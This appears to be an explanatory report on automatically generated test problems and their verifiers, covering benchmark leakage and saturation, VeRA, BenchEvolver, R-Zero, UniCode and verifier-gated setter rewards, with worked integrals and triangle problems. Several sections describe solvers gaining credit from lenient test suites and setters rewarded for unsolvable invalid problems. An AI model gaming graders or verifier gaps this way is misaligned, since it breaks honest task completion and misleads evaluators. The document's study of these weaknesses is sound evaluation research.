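# Automatically Generated Test Problems: Benchmark Overfitting, Misleading Stress Tests and Verifier Documentation

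## What is a generated test problem, and what does its verifier do?

A benchmark is a set of problems with known answers that researchers use to compare AI systems. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the problems are often mathematics, programming exercises or science questions, and the score is usually the percentage that the model gets right. People wrote most of the well-known benchmarks, but programs and language models now write test problems too, each with an answer attached. They produce more problems than any team of people could read, so a verifier, which is a program or another model, decides which ones are sound enough to keep.

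### Why generate problems at all

Fixed benchmarks leak into the text that models learn from. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, note that a developer can put the problems into the training data on purpose, a web crawl can collect them along with their solutions, and a model with internet access can look up the answers during the test. For evidence, they rewrote problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, with new numbers, names and wording but the same logic, and compared scores on the two versions. GPT-5.1, at its high reasoning setting, scored 16.7 percentage points lower on the rewrites of the 2024 problems and 0.3 points lower on those of the 2025 problems. Both years went through the same rewriting, so familiarity with the older contest explains the difference better than clumsy rewriting does. The contest has only 30 problems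 a year, though, so 16.7 points amounts to about five problems.

Benchmarks also get solved. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult problems written by expert mathematicians and maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (July 2025) gave the best score on Tier 4, the research-level group, as 6.3 percent. The best score in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) was 88 percent, by Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives a figure of 98 percent.

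Part of that climb came from corrections to the benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 percent of the FrontierMath problems, and scores rose across the board. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro had already scored 38 percent on Tier 4 before the corrections, and leakage does not seem to explain that score. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4, with their solutions. Its model solved 25 percent of those problems and 55 percent of the ones Epoch AI had held back. A model that had memorised answers should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see, although with so few problems the difference is not statistically significant.

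*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks for saturation, which it defines as the top models scoring near the benchmark's ceiling, with differences no larger than noise. Its index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 when the top five models tie and approaches 0 as R grows. It was 0.7 or higher on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which means the gap was less than about 0.6 standard errors.

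That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues compute the standard error. They treat a benchmark of n problems as if it had only √n, so 1,000 problems count as about 32, which makes near-ties much more likely. With the full n, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18 percent stayed in the same saturation category. The index also registers a tie among models that all do badly. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough figure, though the FrontierMath case alone shows how quickly a difficult benchmark can become saturated.

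Replacing the problems by hand is slow. Cheng and colleagues estimate that one competition problem takes days of a professional mathematician's time. To finish Tier 4, Epoch AI brought several dozen mathematicians together for a two-day retreat, paid them travel stipends, and expected each to arrive with a problem prepared. Cheng and colleagues instead had a language model turn the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, into small programs that produce variants. This cost roughly $100, and each further variant takes milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Converting 270 harder contest problems cost about $3,000.

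It is less clear that generated problems last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between the 14 benchmarks that fill in templates and the 46 that do not. Fully synthetic benchmarks showed little saturation, but they are also recent. A better argument for generation may be that it can produce larger test sets, which tended to be less saturated in the same data.

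### One integral from start to finish

The basic terms are easiest to learn on an example, and a good small one comes from Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*. The setter is the program or model that writes new problems. Here it is a language model. It receives a simple function to start from, x − arctan x, and divides it by 1 + x²:

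F(x) = (x − arctan x) / (1 + x²)

Next comes the derivative. By the quotient rule its numerator is (1 − 1/(1 + x²))·(1 + x²) − 2x·(x − arctan x). The first product equals x², so the whole numerator reduces to 2x·arctan x − x², and

F′(x) = (2x·arctan x − x²) / (1 + x²)²

The setter now hides F and asks for the integral of its derivative, (2x·arctan x − x²)/(1 + x²)². The setter stores F with the problem as the reference answer.

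Writing this problem took a few lines of routine calculus, but solving it takes more work. For example, you can integrate the arctangent term by parts and work out the integral of 1/(1 + x²)² separately, after which the leftover arctangents cancel. Because differentiation follows fixed rules and integration often needs a good guess, a setter can produce integrals that it could not solve itself.

A solver is a model whose attempts show how difficult a problem is, and in many pipelines it later trains on the problems too. A difficult problem is one that models often fail, and the pass rate is the share of the solver's attempts that the grader marks correct. Lai and colleagues estimate the pass rate from ten attempts, which takes little compute but gives only a rough estimate. If a solver gets a problem right one time in four, it will still fail all ten attempts about 6 percent of the time,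 so "never solved" in such a pipeline means only that ten attempts failed.

For integrals, Lai and colleagues use SymPy, a free program for symbolic algebra, as the verifier. It differentiates the stored F and compares the result with the integrand in the problem. If the two match, the problem enters the set.

This check is needed because language models make mistakes, and a model that uses complicated functions in the problems it writes makes more of them. In one run, Lai and colleagues had 18,663 generated integrals after removing duplicates and output they could not parse, and the verifier kept 4,076 of these.

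The same program also grades the solver's attempts. Suppose a solver drops the x and answers −arctan x/(1 + x²). The derivative of that is (2x·arctan x − 1)/(1 + x²)², with a 1 where the problem has x², so the verifier rejects the attempt. A solver that writes x/(1 + x²) − arctan x/(1 + x²) + 7 passes, because the expression is F rearranged, plus a constant that disappears on differentiation. A grader that compared the text of the two answers would have failed it.

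Admitting a problem and grading an attempt are separate tasks, though they are easy to confuse when one program does both. Admission checks whether the problem is valid, meaning that its wording determines a single answer (for an integral, up to an added constant), and whether the stored reference answer is that answer. Grading takes the problem as given and checks only what the solver wrote. In either task, a verifier can pass something wrong (a false acceptance) or refuse something right (a false rejection). A false rejection at admission wastes a good problem but does little other harm, whereas a false rejection in grading counts against the model.

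### Hard verifiers and soft verifiers

SymPy's check is a hard verifier, which means it runs a fixed computation. A test suite is also a hard verifier. It runs a submitted program on prepared inputs and compares the outputs. A soft verifier relies on a language model's judgement.

Lai and colleagues use a soft verifier for general mathematics. In one example, their setter turns "How many positive divisors does 6! have?" into a question about how many positive divisors of 10! are perfect squares. A short program could check the answer, 30, but no fixed program can check everything that a mathematics contest might ask. So a language model reads the old problem, the new problem and the proposed solution, and returns true or false on several points, including whether the wording is unambiguous and whether the solution is correct.

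In this setting, the language model screens each problem, and a separate routine extracts the solver's final answer and compares it with the reference answer. If the language model accepts a problem whose reference answer is wrong, the routine will mark correct attempts as wrong, even if it compares the answers accurately.

The word "hard" has two independent senses in this literature. In the title of the paper by Lai and colleagues it means difficult, and in "hard verifier" it means that the check is a fixed computation. A hard verifier such as SymPy can check both trivial and difficult integrals, and a language model, which is not a hard verifier, can judge problems that most solvers fail. A hard verifier doesn't have to be strict, since a test suite with three easy inputs is also a fixed computation. From here on, this report calls problems "difficult" and only verifiers "hard".

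### How a score goes wrong

Benchmark overfitting is a gain in score that does not carry over to other problems testing the same ability. It can happen when a solver learns patterns specific to one setter's problems. For example, if a setter often builds integrals from answers with denominator 1 + x², many of the integrands will have denominator (1 + x²)². A solver can then skip most of the work by assuming an answer of the form N(x)/(1 + x²) and looking for an N that fits. It would do well on this setter's problems but no better than before on integrals from a textbook.

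Lenient grading has the same effect on the score. *HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60 percent of the programs that pass the tests of APPS, a collection of programming problems, are wrong, and that 46 percent of those that pass the tests of CodeContests, a similar collection, are too slow. Both graders are test suites, which makes them hard verifiers. A model trained against such tests can receive credit for programs that do not work.

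Defective problems, by contrast, lower a score. If the setter had stored (x + arctan x)/(1 + x²) by mistake for the integral above, nobody had checked it at admission, and the grader compared each attempt with the stored answer, every correct attempt would fail. The pass rate would be zero or close to it, and the problem would look like one of the hardest in the set. This is most dangerous in a stress test, a set of problems chosen to be difficult to show where a model fails, because a search for the lowest pass rates will find broken problems along with difficult ones.

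Both errors can occur in one benchmark. In SWE-bench Verified, models repair real software and test suites grade the repairs. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks that models frequently failed had tests that reject working solutions, while scores increasingly reflected exposure to the same code during training. The first error lowers the score and the second raises it, and the size of either effect can't be determined from the total. Both can also occur without generated problems, as the repairs to FrontierMath show. A generated problem, however, may have no author who can explain what it meant, and it may never have been checked except by the verifier.

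A verifier assumption is something that the verifier does not check but that must be true for its verdict to mean what people take it to mean. For the integral, one such assumption is that the solver is given the same integrand that SymPy uses in its check. Lai and colleagues warn in their paper's limitations section that verifier-backed generation can speed up benchmark overfitting or yield misleading stress tests "when verifier assumptions are undocumented". They name three safeguards: explicit documentation of the verifier, separate claims for results that rest on hard and on soft verifiers, and independent validation by people, models or tools that had no part in making the problem or its verifier. They give the warning and the safeguards in a single paragraph and do not test whether the safeguards work.

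## How are difficult problems generated with an answer attached?

Differentiation turned a ready-made answer into the integral in the previous section, but few subjects have an operation like that. In other subjects, the reference answer has to come from a program that computes it, from an existing solution that a model modifies, or from a vote among the solvers. The source affects how far you can trust the answer and limits how difficult the problems can become.

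### Writing a program for each problem

Cheng and colleagues have a language model convert an existing problem (the seed) into a template, a generator and a verifier. The template is the text of the problem with gaps. The generator is a program that picks values for the gaps, and the verifier is a program that checks those values and computes the answer. In their simplest example, the seed problem is to find how many apples Alice has left after she gives 2 of her 5 apples to Bob. The template leaves gaps for the two names, the number of apples n and the number k she gives away. The generator picks two different names and whole numbers with 0 < k < n < 100. The verifier checks these conditions again and returns n − k.

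Once the template and the two programs exist, producing another problem takes no language model. VeRA's verifier computes the reference answer itself, whereas SymPy, in the integral example, compared an integrand and its antiderivative that the setter had supplied. VeRA's verifier has nothing to compare its answer with, and a mistake in it spreads to every problem made from the template. Cheng and colleagues therefore test each verifier before they use it. If the new problems keep the seed's logic, the program has to return the seed's known answer on the seed's own numbers. If the logic changes, there is no known answer, so another language model judges whether the computed answers are right.

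VeRA-E, the "equivalent" mode, keeps the logic and changes the numbers, names, wording and sometimes the language. VeRA-H, the "hardened" mode, changes the task itself. For example, Alice might then buy m more apples, which makes the answer n − k + m.

A problem from the 2024 AIME shows the two modes better. It concerns a triangle ABC. The circle through its corners has centre O and radius R = 13, and the circle that touches its sides has centre I and radius r = 6. The lines IA and OI meet at a right angle, and the question asks for the product AB·AC. The equivalent verifier computes it in three steps:

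OI² = R(R − 2r)

IA² = R² − OI²

AB·AC = IA² + 4Rr

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives 6Rr, which is 468 for the original numbers. A variant with R = 14 and r = 5 has the answer 420. Changing the numbers will expose a solver that has memorized 468, but not one that has memorized the formula 6Rr, since the formula gives the right answer to every variant.

The hardened version replaces the right angle with a different one. The Pythagorean theorem no longer gives IA, so the solver has to use the law of cosines and solve a quadratic equation. In one example, the angle between IA and OI is 60°, R = 15 and r = 5, and the verifier returns 600.

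That answer assumes that the angle AIO is 60°. The example as printed gives only the angle between IA and OI, and two lines that cross at 60° also cross at 120°. If AIO is 120°, the same calculation gives 375, and a triangle with those measurements exists. The original problem used a 90° angle, where both readings agree, so it did not have this ambiguity. Changing the angle made the problem harder but also gave it a second defensible answer, and the verifier computes only one of them.

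In the third mode, VeRA-H Pro, a language model reads five hardened variants of each seed and picks the one it considers hardest. It is instructed to consider factors such as the number of steps, tricky reasoning and boundary cases. No solver attempts the problems first. VeRA therefore relies on an instruction to the model that writes the variants to make them difficult and, in the Pro mode, on another model's opinion of them. Neither guarantees a lower pass rate, and on AMO-Bench, a set of contest problems, models scored higher on average on the hardened variants than on the seeds.

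Harder seeds cost more to convert. The cost was about 8 cents per seed for GSM8K and about $11 per seed for the contest problems. Failed attempts probably explain part of the gap. The language model produced an acceptable equivalent program for all 1,319 GSM8K seeds on its first try. Of 100 seeds from the harder Beyond-AIME collection, it succeeded with 63 on the first try and 89 within twenty tries. For the other 11, the software puts a new opening phrase in front of the seed question and flags the result as a fallback, which matters when interpreting scores on those "equivalent" problems.

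### Starting from a working solution

*BenchEvolver* (2026) applies the trick behind the integral to programming. Each task has a written statement, a reference solution, a hidden set of tests, and software that runs submissions against the tests. The setter first modifies the old reference solution, then writes a statement to fit the new program and chooses test inputs. The system runs the new program on those inputs to get the expected outputs. In the usual order, a setter writes the statement first and then has to find out whether a correct solution exists.

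The setter is also instructed to make the task harder by changing it so that the old method is no longer sufficient, not by adding a longer story around the same algorithm. For example, larger inputs might make the old method too slow, or the task might now need a more elaborate data structure.

With this route, unlike with the integral, nothing guarantees that a model's written statement describes its program. If the statement leaves out a condition, the tests will still be based on the program, and a solver that follows the statement will fail them.

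*BenchEvolver* therefore adds two more sources of answers for competition problems, both based only on the problem statement and not the reference solution. One is a brute-force program, which tries every possibility and so works only on small inputs. The other works out the outputs of the public examples. When these two and the reference solution disagree, the pattern of disagreement helps to locate the fault, and the system tries a limited number of repairs before it rejects the task. Brute force rarely works for scientific code, so the system instead obtains a fresh solution from the statement and runs it against the tests.

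The system measures difficulty only after that. Each target model gets several attempts (four in the main comparisons), and an attempt succeeds only if the program passes every hidden test. The system accepts a task if its pass rate is lower than the seed's.

Working from the solution seems to help. *BenchEvolver* took 65 seeds from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, and used GPT-5.4-mini as the setter. The full system produced at least one accepted task from 45 of the seeds, compared with 29 for a version that wrote the statement first. Of the accepted tasks, 97.7 percent from the full system were valid, compared with 79.3 percent from the other version. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged validity, so these percentages include any errors it made. They also depend on the setter, and with Gemini-3-Flash the full system's figure was 89.9 percent.

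A model can fail coding problems it wrote itself, just as it can write integrals it can't solve. Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote 55 tasks from seeds in LiveCodeBench's hard group. Its pass rate was 96.5 percent on the seeds and 56.8 percent on its own tasks. Selection explains part of that drop, because Gemini-3.1-Pro was also one of the two target models whose failures decided which tasks to accept. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which wasn't used in the selection, also fell, from 83.7 to 23.2 percent. Broken tasks could cause a drop like that too, but GPT-5.5, which wasn't used in the selection either, still passed 62.3 percent of the time, so most of the tasks must be solvable as graded.

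For the public benchmark, LiveCodeBench-Plus, human reviewers scored the quality of each new task from 1 to 5, and only tasks that scored at least 3 were kept. A second filter kept tasks whose pass rate across eight models was between 5 and 75 percent. Together the filters reduced 90 new tasks to 64. The lower limit removes tasks that almost no model solves, since they may be defective, but it also removes valid tasks that are very difficult.

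### Letting the solvers vote

VeRA and *BenchEvolver* both need seeds that somebody else wrote, but *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does not. It starts with two copies of the same language model, a Challenger (the setter) and a Solver. The Challenger writes problems near the limit of what the Solver can do. The Solver attempts each one several times, and its most common answer becomes the reference answer. The Solver then trains on the results, which moves the limit, and the cycle repeats.

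The Challenger's problems don't need to come with a solution, so this method works in any subject where you can compare final answers. But the reference answer comes from the model that the problem is supposed to test.

Suppose the Solver makes ten attempts at a problem. Four give 12, three give 18, and the other three give three different numbers. The vote selects 12 as the stored answer. If the true answer is 18, training will then reward the four attempts that made the common mistake and penalise the three that got the problem right. The recorded pass rate will be 40 percent, although the true one is 30 percent, because the vote measures how often attempts agree, not how often they are correct.

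Voting works much better when the wrong answers differ from one another. If the three attempts that answered 18 had been correct and the other seven had all given different wrong answers, three votes would have been enough to choose the right label. More attempts help in that case, but not when a problem has a tempting wrong answer, because a larger vote only makes the Solver's most common answer more certain to win.

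If none of the Solver's attempts is correct, voting cannot give the right label, because it chooses the label from those attempts. According to Lai and colleagues, R-Zero requires at least one answer in support of the label and drops a problem that has none. So a problem that the Solver cannot solve either leaves the pool or stays in it with a wrong answer attached. You would expect this to happen more often as the Challenger's problems get harder, unless the Solver improves just as fast.

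Lai and colleagues looked for the effect in integrals, where SymPy can check the labels of both systems. R-Zero's valid problems were concentrated at higher pass rates. In their own system, valid problems the solver never got right made up 4.6 percent of everything generated in the first round, 7.0 percent in the second and 8.7 percent in the third. The two sets of pass rates are not quite comparable because each system used its own solver, and the comparison comes from the developers of the rival method. However, R-Zero's lack of never-solved problems follows from its voting rule, so it doesn't depend on the measurement.

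Some later systems bring in material from outside the loop. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's cycle but shows the Challenger a few human-written problems, and trains on mid-difficulty problems from both the generated and human-written pools. This may well help the Challenger produce more sensible problems, but it doesn't verify the answer to any particular new problem. The same paper describes another system, Absolute Zero, which gets an outside check on answers by restricting itself to tasks it can run as Python code.

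### Paying the setter only for valid problems

The system that Lai and colleagues built, VHG (short for verifier-backed hard problem generation), also trains a setter against a solver. The difference is that the setter has to supply the reference answer, and a verifier rules on the pair before the solver's failures count for anything. The setter's reward is

R = 1[V(x, y\*) = 1] · (1 − Acc(x, y\*))

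Here x is the problem, y\* is the reference answer, and Acc is the solver's pass rate. The first factor, the gate, equals 1 if the verifier V accepts the pair and 0 if it doesn't.

For example, the setter might present the integrand e^(−x²), which has no elementary antiderivative, with some wrong F as the answer. If the solver fails all ten attempts, Acc is 0, and without the gate the reward would be 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible. The gate makes the reward 0 because SymPy differentiates F and the result doesn't match the integrand.

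| What the setter wrote | Attempts correct | Reward without gate | Reward with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, easy | 9 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Valid, difficult | 2 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Valid, never solved | 0 of 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Invalid, never solved | 0 of 10 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows show why the gate matters. Reinforcement learning makes the setter more likely to write the kinds of problems that received a high reward. Without the gate, a broken problem receives as much reward as the best valid one and is far easier to write. The simplest form of self-play uses this ungated reward. R-Zero instead rewards its Challenger for problems at the limit of the Solver's ability, which should make the Challenger less likely to write problems the Solver has no chance of solving.

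Lai and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, as both setter and solver. Before the reinforcement learning began, the setter trained on sample problems from a DeepSeek chat model, so it did not have to discover the format by itself. The solver then stayed fixed while the setter learned. In the first round on integrals, the setter developed like this:

| Training step | Valid problems | Pass rate on the valid ones | Average reward |
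|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.6% | 36.2% | 0.20 |
| 50 | 65.2% | 42.0% | 0.38 |
| 200 | 75.5% | 17.6% | 0.62 |

The last column is the share of valid problems multiplied by the solver's failure rate on them. Over the first 50 steps, the setter learned to write valid problems, but these were slightly easier than before. Its problems then became harder. Of all the problems it wrote, the share that were both valid and solved at most three times in ten rose from 27.5 percent at step 50 to 58.5 percent at step 200.

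The formula may explain why validity improved first. At step 0, making every problem valid, but no more difficult, would have raised the setter's average reward from 0.20 to 0.64. Making the valid problems unsolvable, with just as many invalid ones, would have raised it to 0.31. By step 50, perfect difficulty would have earned more than perfect validity, 0.65 compared with 0.58. These figures are upper limits and don't measure how easy either improvement is to make. Lai and colleagues ran the training only once per round, so the switch might come at a different step in another run.

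The reward protects against invalid problems only as well as V detects them. In general mathematics, V is a language model. If it accepts an invalid problem that nobody can solve, the setter again receives the full reward of 1. Lai and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge while the setter trained, and had GPT-5.4 recheck candidates before the solver trained on them.

The reward also treats all difficulty alike. Lai and colleagues print two integrals that none of the sampled attempts by Qwen3-4B-Base solved. The first starts from the function

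g(x) = 3e^(∛x) · (x^(2/3) − 2∛x + 2)

and the setter multiplied g by ln x and differentiated. The product rule for three factors gives three terms, and the problem simply lists them, without simplification. A student who recognises the pattern can read off the answer, g(x)·ln x. The second example is another product rule written out in full. Both are valid and the solver failed both, so both earned a reward of 1 or close to it, but what they test is mostly whether a model can recognise a product rule in a long expression.

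The setter's expressions got longer. If you count every operation, variable and constant as one unit, the average valid integral grew from 24 units at the end of the first round to 31 and then 44. Longer expressions and deeper reasoning could both lower the pass rate, and the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

It gives no reason to prefer variety either. One analysis of the first round found only 102 distinct integrals among 249 valid ones. Some of the repetition comes from asking for ten problems per starting function. Before training a solver, the pipeline removes duplicates and problems with a pass rate below 0.1 or above 0.9. Problems that were never solved can still go into challenge sets for larger models, where a wrong reference answer would do the most harm.

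### Brute force on small inputs, a vote on large ones

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) also use a vote in *UniCode*, but they screen the voters. They took 600 programming problems from sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces and had a language model, mainly OpenAI's o4-mini, write new problems based on them.

The rewriting follows five patterns. The mildest only changes the story. Another changes a rule. For example, a well-known exercise asks for the longest increasing sequence you can pick from a list without reordering it. In the list 3, 1, 2, 2, 5, the answer is 1, 2, 5. If the rule allows equal neighbours, the answer becomes 1, 2, 2, 5, and a program that reproduces the textbook solution fails. A third pattern makes the input larger. The simple method compares every pair of numbers, which takes billions of comparisons for a list of 100,000, so the solver has to find a faster algorithm.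 The last two patterns chain several algorithms together or merge ideas that rarely appear in the same problem.

A new problem of this kind has no reference solution, and the test suite needs a correct output for every input. Zheng and colleagues get the outputs in three stages:

1. A language model writes a brute-force program, which supplies the outputs for small inputs. Several candidate programs have to agree before the pipeline relies on one. Language models also write a group of faster programs, and only those that match the brute-force outputs on every small input stay in the pool.
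2. The surviving programs run on the large inputs, where brute force would take too long. An output becomes the reference answer if more than half of the programs produce it.
3. If there is no majority, a strong language model chooses between the two most common outputs. When it can't decide, the pipeline discards the input.

The majority in the second stage is stronger evidence than R-Zero's, because each program has already passed a test that doesn't depend on the other programs. The majority can still be wrong, since several programs could share a shortcut that works on every small input, pass the first stage, and then produce the majority answer on large inputs. The brute-force program is also generated from the same problem statement as the others, so if the statement is ambiguous, its outputs reflect only one reading.

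Zheng and colleagues checked how often the outputs are right by running the pipeline on an existing collection with human-curated tests. Of the generated tests, 94.5 percent were correct, at a cost of about 4 cents per problem. UniCode puts 50 inputs in each suite, so if the errors were spread evenly, an average suite would contain two or three wrong outputs. Where a program has to pass every test, a single wrong output rejects every correct program. The errors probably cluster in a few problems instead, since a pool of programs based on a misreading of the problem will give wrong outputs for many of its inputs. Experts who reviewed 113 of UniCode's own problems judged 98.2 percent valid, which fits clustering better than an even spread.

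Zheng and colleagues also reviewed 115 problems that every model had failed and removed nine (7.8 percent) because of ambiguous examples or flawed tests, compared with two (1.8 percent) in the expert review. Both counts are small, so the ratio is uncertain, but defects seem more common among problems that no model solved.

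## What does a hard verifier prove?

A hard verifier proves that a relation holds between formal objects, for example between two expressions, or between a program and a list of expected outputs. People tend to take a pass as evidence that the problem is also sound and that solving it takes a particular ability. That follows only if the formal object matches the question as worded, the question has only one answer, and it tests what the benchmark is about. The computation checks none of these conditions. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they list VeRA's limitations, noting that the verifier certifies the answer for a set of values but not that the question built from those values is clear.

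### What SymPy establishes about an integral

Lai and colleagues don't say how their verifier checks that F′, the derivative of the stored answer, equals the integrand f. Checking whether two expressions are equal is difficult in general.

SymPy offers several ways to test whether two expressions are equal. The simplest compares how they are written, so it treats (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 as different. You can also subtract one expression from the other and check whether SymPy simplifies the difference to zero, or substitute random numbers for x and compare the results.

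In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide, for every expression in a certain class, whether it equals zero for all x. The class consists of expressions built from x, the rational numbers, π and ln 2, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, sines, exponentials and absolute values.

The proof starts from the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Since sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, one can use sines to build, for each of these equations, an expression A(x) that is negative somewhere if and only if the equation has a solution. Then |A(x)| − A(x) is zero for all x exactly when the equation has no solution. An algorithm that could always recognise whether an expression is zero for all x could therefore decide which of the equations have solutions, so no such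 algorithm exists.

The theorem is about the worst case, and an integral of a few dozen symbols will usually simplify. Sometimes, though, the software fails to reduce a difference that is zero. A cautious verifier rejects any answer it can't show to be equal, so the usual result is a false rejection. A false acceptance needs a different fault, such as a simplification rule that doesn't always hold, or a numerical test that misses the values of x where the expressions differ.

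At admission, the verifier may falsely reject some kinds of problems more often than others. At the end of the first training round, it still rejected about a quarter of the setter's integrals. Lai and colleagues don't report how many of these were correct problems that SymPy could not simplify, but SymPy is most likely to fail on long expressions. The setter gets no reward for a rejected problem, so over time it should learn to produce more answers whose derivatives SymPy handles well.

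A match between two formulas also doesn't show for which values of x it holds. For example, the usual answer for the integral of 1/(1 + x²) is arctan x, but −arctan(1/x) has the same derivative, so it passes as well. It is undefined at x = 0 and jumps there. Using it to compute the area under the curve from −1 to 1 gives −π/2, although the curve lies entirely above the axis and the correct area is π/2. The verifier was right to accept −arctan(1/x) if the question only asks for an expression whose derivative is the integrand, but this is a false acceptance if the question asks for an antiderivative on the whole number line.

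Roots cause a similar problem. √(x²) equals x when x is positive and −x when x is negative. If the user declares that x is positive, SymPy accepts x²/2 as the integral of √(x²). Without that declaration, SymPy treats x as a complex number and the same answer fails. Complex numbers also have several cube roots, and software has to pick one (mathematicians call this choosing a branch). At school the cube root of −8 is −2, but in SymPy (−8)^(1/3) equals the complex number 1 + i√3. A solver that simplifies ∛(x³) to x is right by the school convention, but the check may reject this answer.

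Lai and colleagues print integrals full of cube roots without stating whether x is positive, real or complex. The omission probably makes no difference for these integrals, because the rule for differentiating powers is the same on every branch. Lai and colleagues also call hard verification "nearly 100% reliable", which is reasonable if it refers to the equation F′ = f, but less clearly so if it refers to everything a calculus teacher would want from an answer.

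Satisfying the equation also doesn't show that a problem is worth asking. The integral verifier checks only that both expressions are well formed and that F′ matches f. A setter can meet both conditions by returning the function it started from, which produces a valid problem but doesn't require a trained setter. In Lai and colleagues' training runs, 4.6 percent of the stored answers were copies of the starting function, compared with 6.6 percent on the validation set.

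### One question, two triangles

The answer to VeRA's hardened triangle problem may not be unique. Its verifier returned 600 for a circumradius R = 15, an inradius r = 5 and an angle of 60° between the lines IA and OI, but a second reading of the angle gives 375. The calculation below, which is not from Cheng and colleagues' paper, shows where the second answer comes from and why both triangles exist.

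The distance between the two centres follows from OI² = R(R − 2r) = 75, so OI = 5√3. The corner A lies on the outer circle, so OA = 15. In the triangle AIO the law of cosines gives

15² = IA² + 75 − 2 · IA · 5√3 · cos(AIO)

If the angle AIO is 60°, its cosine is 1/2 and the equation becomes IA² − 5√3 · IA − 150 = 0. The solutions are 10√3 and −5√3, and a program keeps 10√3 because a length can't be negative. If the angle is 120°, the middle term changes sign and the solutions are 5√3 and −10√3. The solution rejected in each case is the negative of the length in the other case.

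You can see the reason in a drawing. A line through I at 60° to OI meets the outer circle twice, once on each side of I, at distances 10√3 and 5√3. Either point can be the corner A. A nineteenth-century theorem by Jean-Victor Poncelet guarantees this: if one triangle fits between two circles, with its corners on the outer circle and its sides touching the inner one, then every point of the outer circle is a corner of such a triangle. The remaining measurements follow from AB·AC = IA² + 4Rr:

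| | Angle AIO = 60° | Angle AIO = 120° |
|---|---|---|
| IA² | 300 | 75 |
| AB·AC | 600 | 375 |
| Side lengths (rounded) | 16.6, 20.5, 29.2 | 12.6, 28.3, 29.9 |

Whether both answers count depends on the full question, which Cheng and colleagues print only in shortened form. If the wording is "angle AIO is 60°", 600 is the only answer. If it is "the lines IA and OI form an angle of 60°", both answers are correct and the benchmark accepts only one. The variant their judge model chose as hardest has the same defect in its printed form. With R = 38, r = 10 and an angle of 75°, the stored answer is 2755.94, and the other triangle gives 1987.34.

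The program correctly solves the equation it was written to solve, and would return 600 every time it ran. Any error lies in how the sentence was translated into the equation. VeRA uses a language model to judge whether the answers to hardened problems are right, and mixes in false answers as a check on the model. But when the answer is a whole number, the false ones are at most 9 away from it, so the model is never given 600 and 375 to compare.

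### Checking a program at one point

Equivalent variants get a different safeguard. Before VeRA uses a program, it runs the program on the seed's own numbers and requires the seed's known answer. For the original triangle problem, with its right angle, the correct formula is 6Rr. A program that computed R·r² by mistake would also pass, because both give 468 when R = 13 and r = 6. The formulas disagree on the other values for which Cheng and colleagues print variants:

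| R | r | Correct answer, 6Rr | Wrong program, R·r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (seed) | 6 (seed) | 468 | 468 |
| 14 | 5 | 420 | 350 |
| 6 | 2 | 72 | 24 |
| 89 | 22 | 11,748 | 43,076 |

A language model is unlikely to make exactly this mistake, but it could plausibly leave out a condition that happens not to matter for the seed. Another seed has 25 white chips, 25 black chips and a 5 by 5 grid. Each row and each column may hold chips of only one colour, and the task is to count the arrangements to which no further chip can be added. For a grid with m rows and n columns, the count is (2^m − 2)(2^n − 2) + 2, which gives the known answer, 902, for the seed. This formula ignores the number of chips. The seed check cannot expose this omission, because 25 chips of each colour are always enough for 25 cells. If the generator later drew a large grid and only a few chips, the formula could give a wrong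 answer. The variant that Cheng and colleagues print has enough chips, and its stored answer of 2 is correct.

Programs that pass the check can certainly be right elsewhere. One seed asks for the probability that you can rotate a randomly coloured octagon so that every blue corner lands where a red corner used to be. A variant uses a polygon with 12 corners, coloured green and purple, and the program returns 2,595, the sum of the fraction's numerator and denominator. You can test this by counting the colourings that work with 0, 1, 2 and up to 6 purple corners:

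1 + 12 + 66 + 220 + 447 + 276 + 72 = 1,094

There are 4,096 colourings in total, so the probability is 547/2,048, and the numerator and denominator do add up to 2,595.

The seed check also depends on the seed's answer being right. If that answer is wrong, a correct program fails and only a program that reproduces the mistake can pass. Cheng and colleagues report that all 1,319 GSM8K seeds passed at the first attempt, and that rewriting removed mislabelled and ambiguous problems from GSM8K. It's hard to see how the check could have removed a mislabelled problem, since the accepted program must return the wrong label when given the seed's numbers. Perhaps most of the faults were ambiguous wordings, which a clearer template can fix.

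Cheng and colleagues nevertheless argue from the check that if a model does worse on equivalent variants than on the seeds, the gap "cannot be blamed on relabeling errors". But they write in their limitations section that incorrect programs remain possible, though rare. How many incorrect programs would it take to produce the gap?

On the 2024 AIME problems, the average score of 16 models fell from 84.5 percent on the seeds to 70.2 percent on the variants. There were 30 seeds and 60 variants, and all the variants of a seed came from one program. If a program is wrong, models get no credit for solving its variants correctly, which lowers the average score by about 84.5/30 = 2.8 points. About five wrong programs out of 30 would explain the whole drop. On the 2025 problems, where the average fell by 7.1 points, it would take about three.

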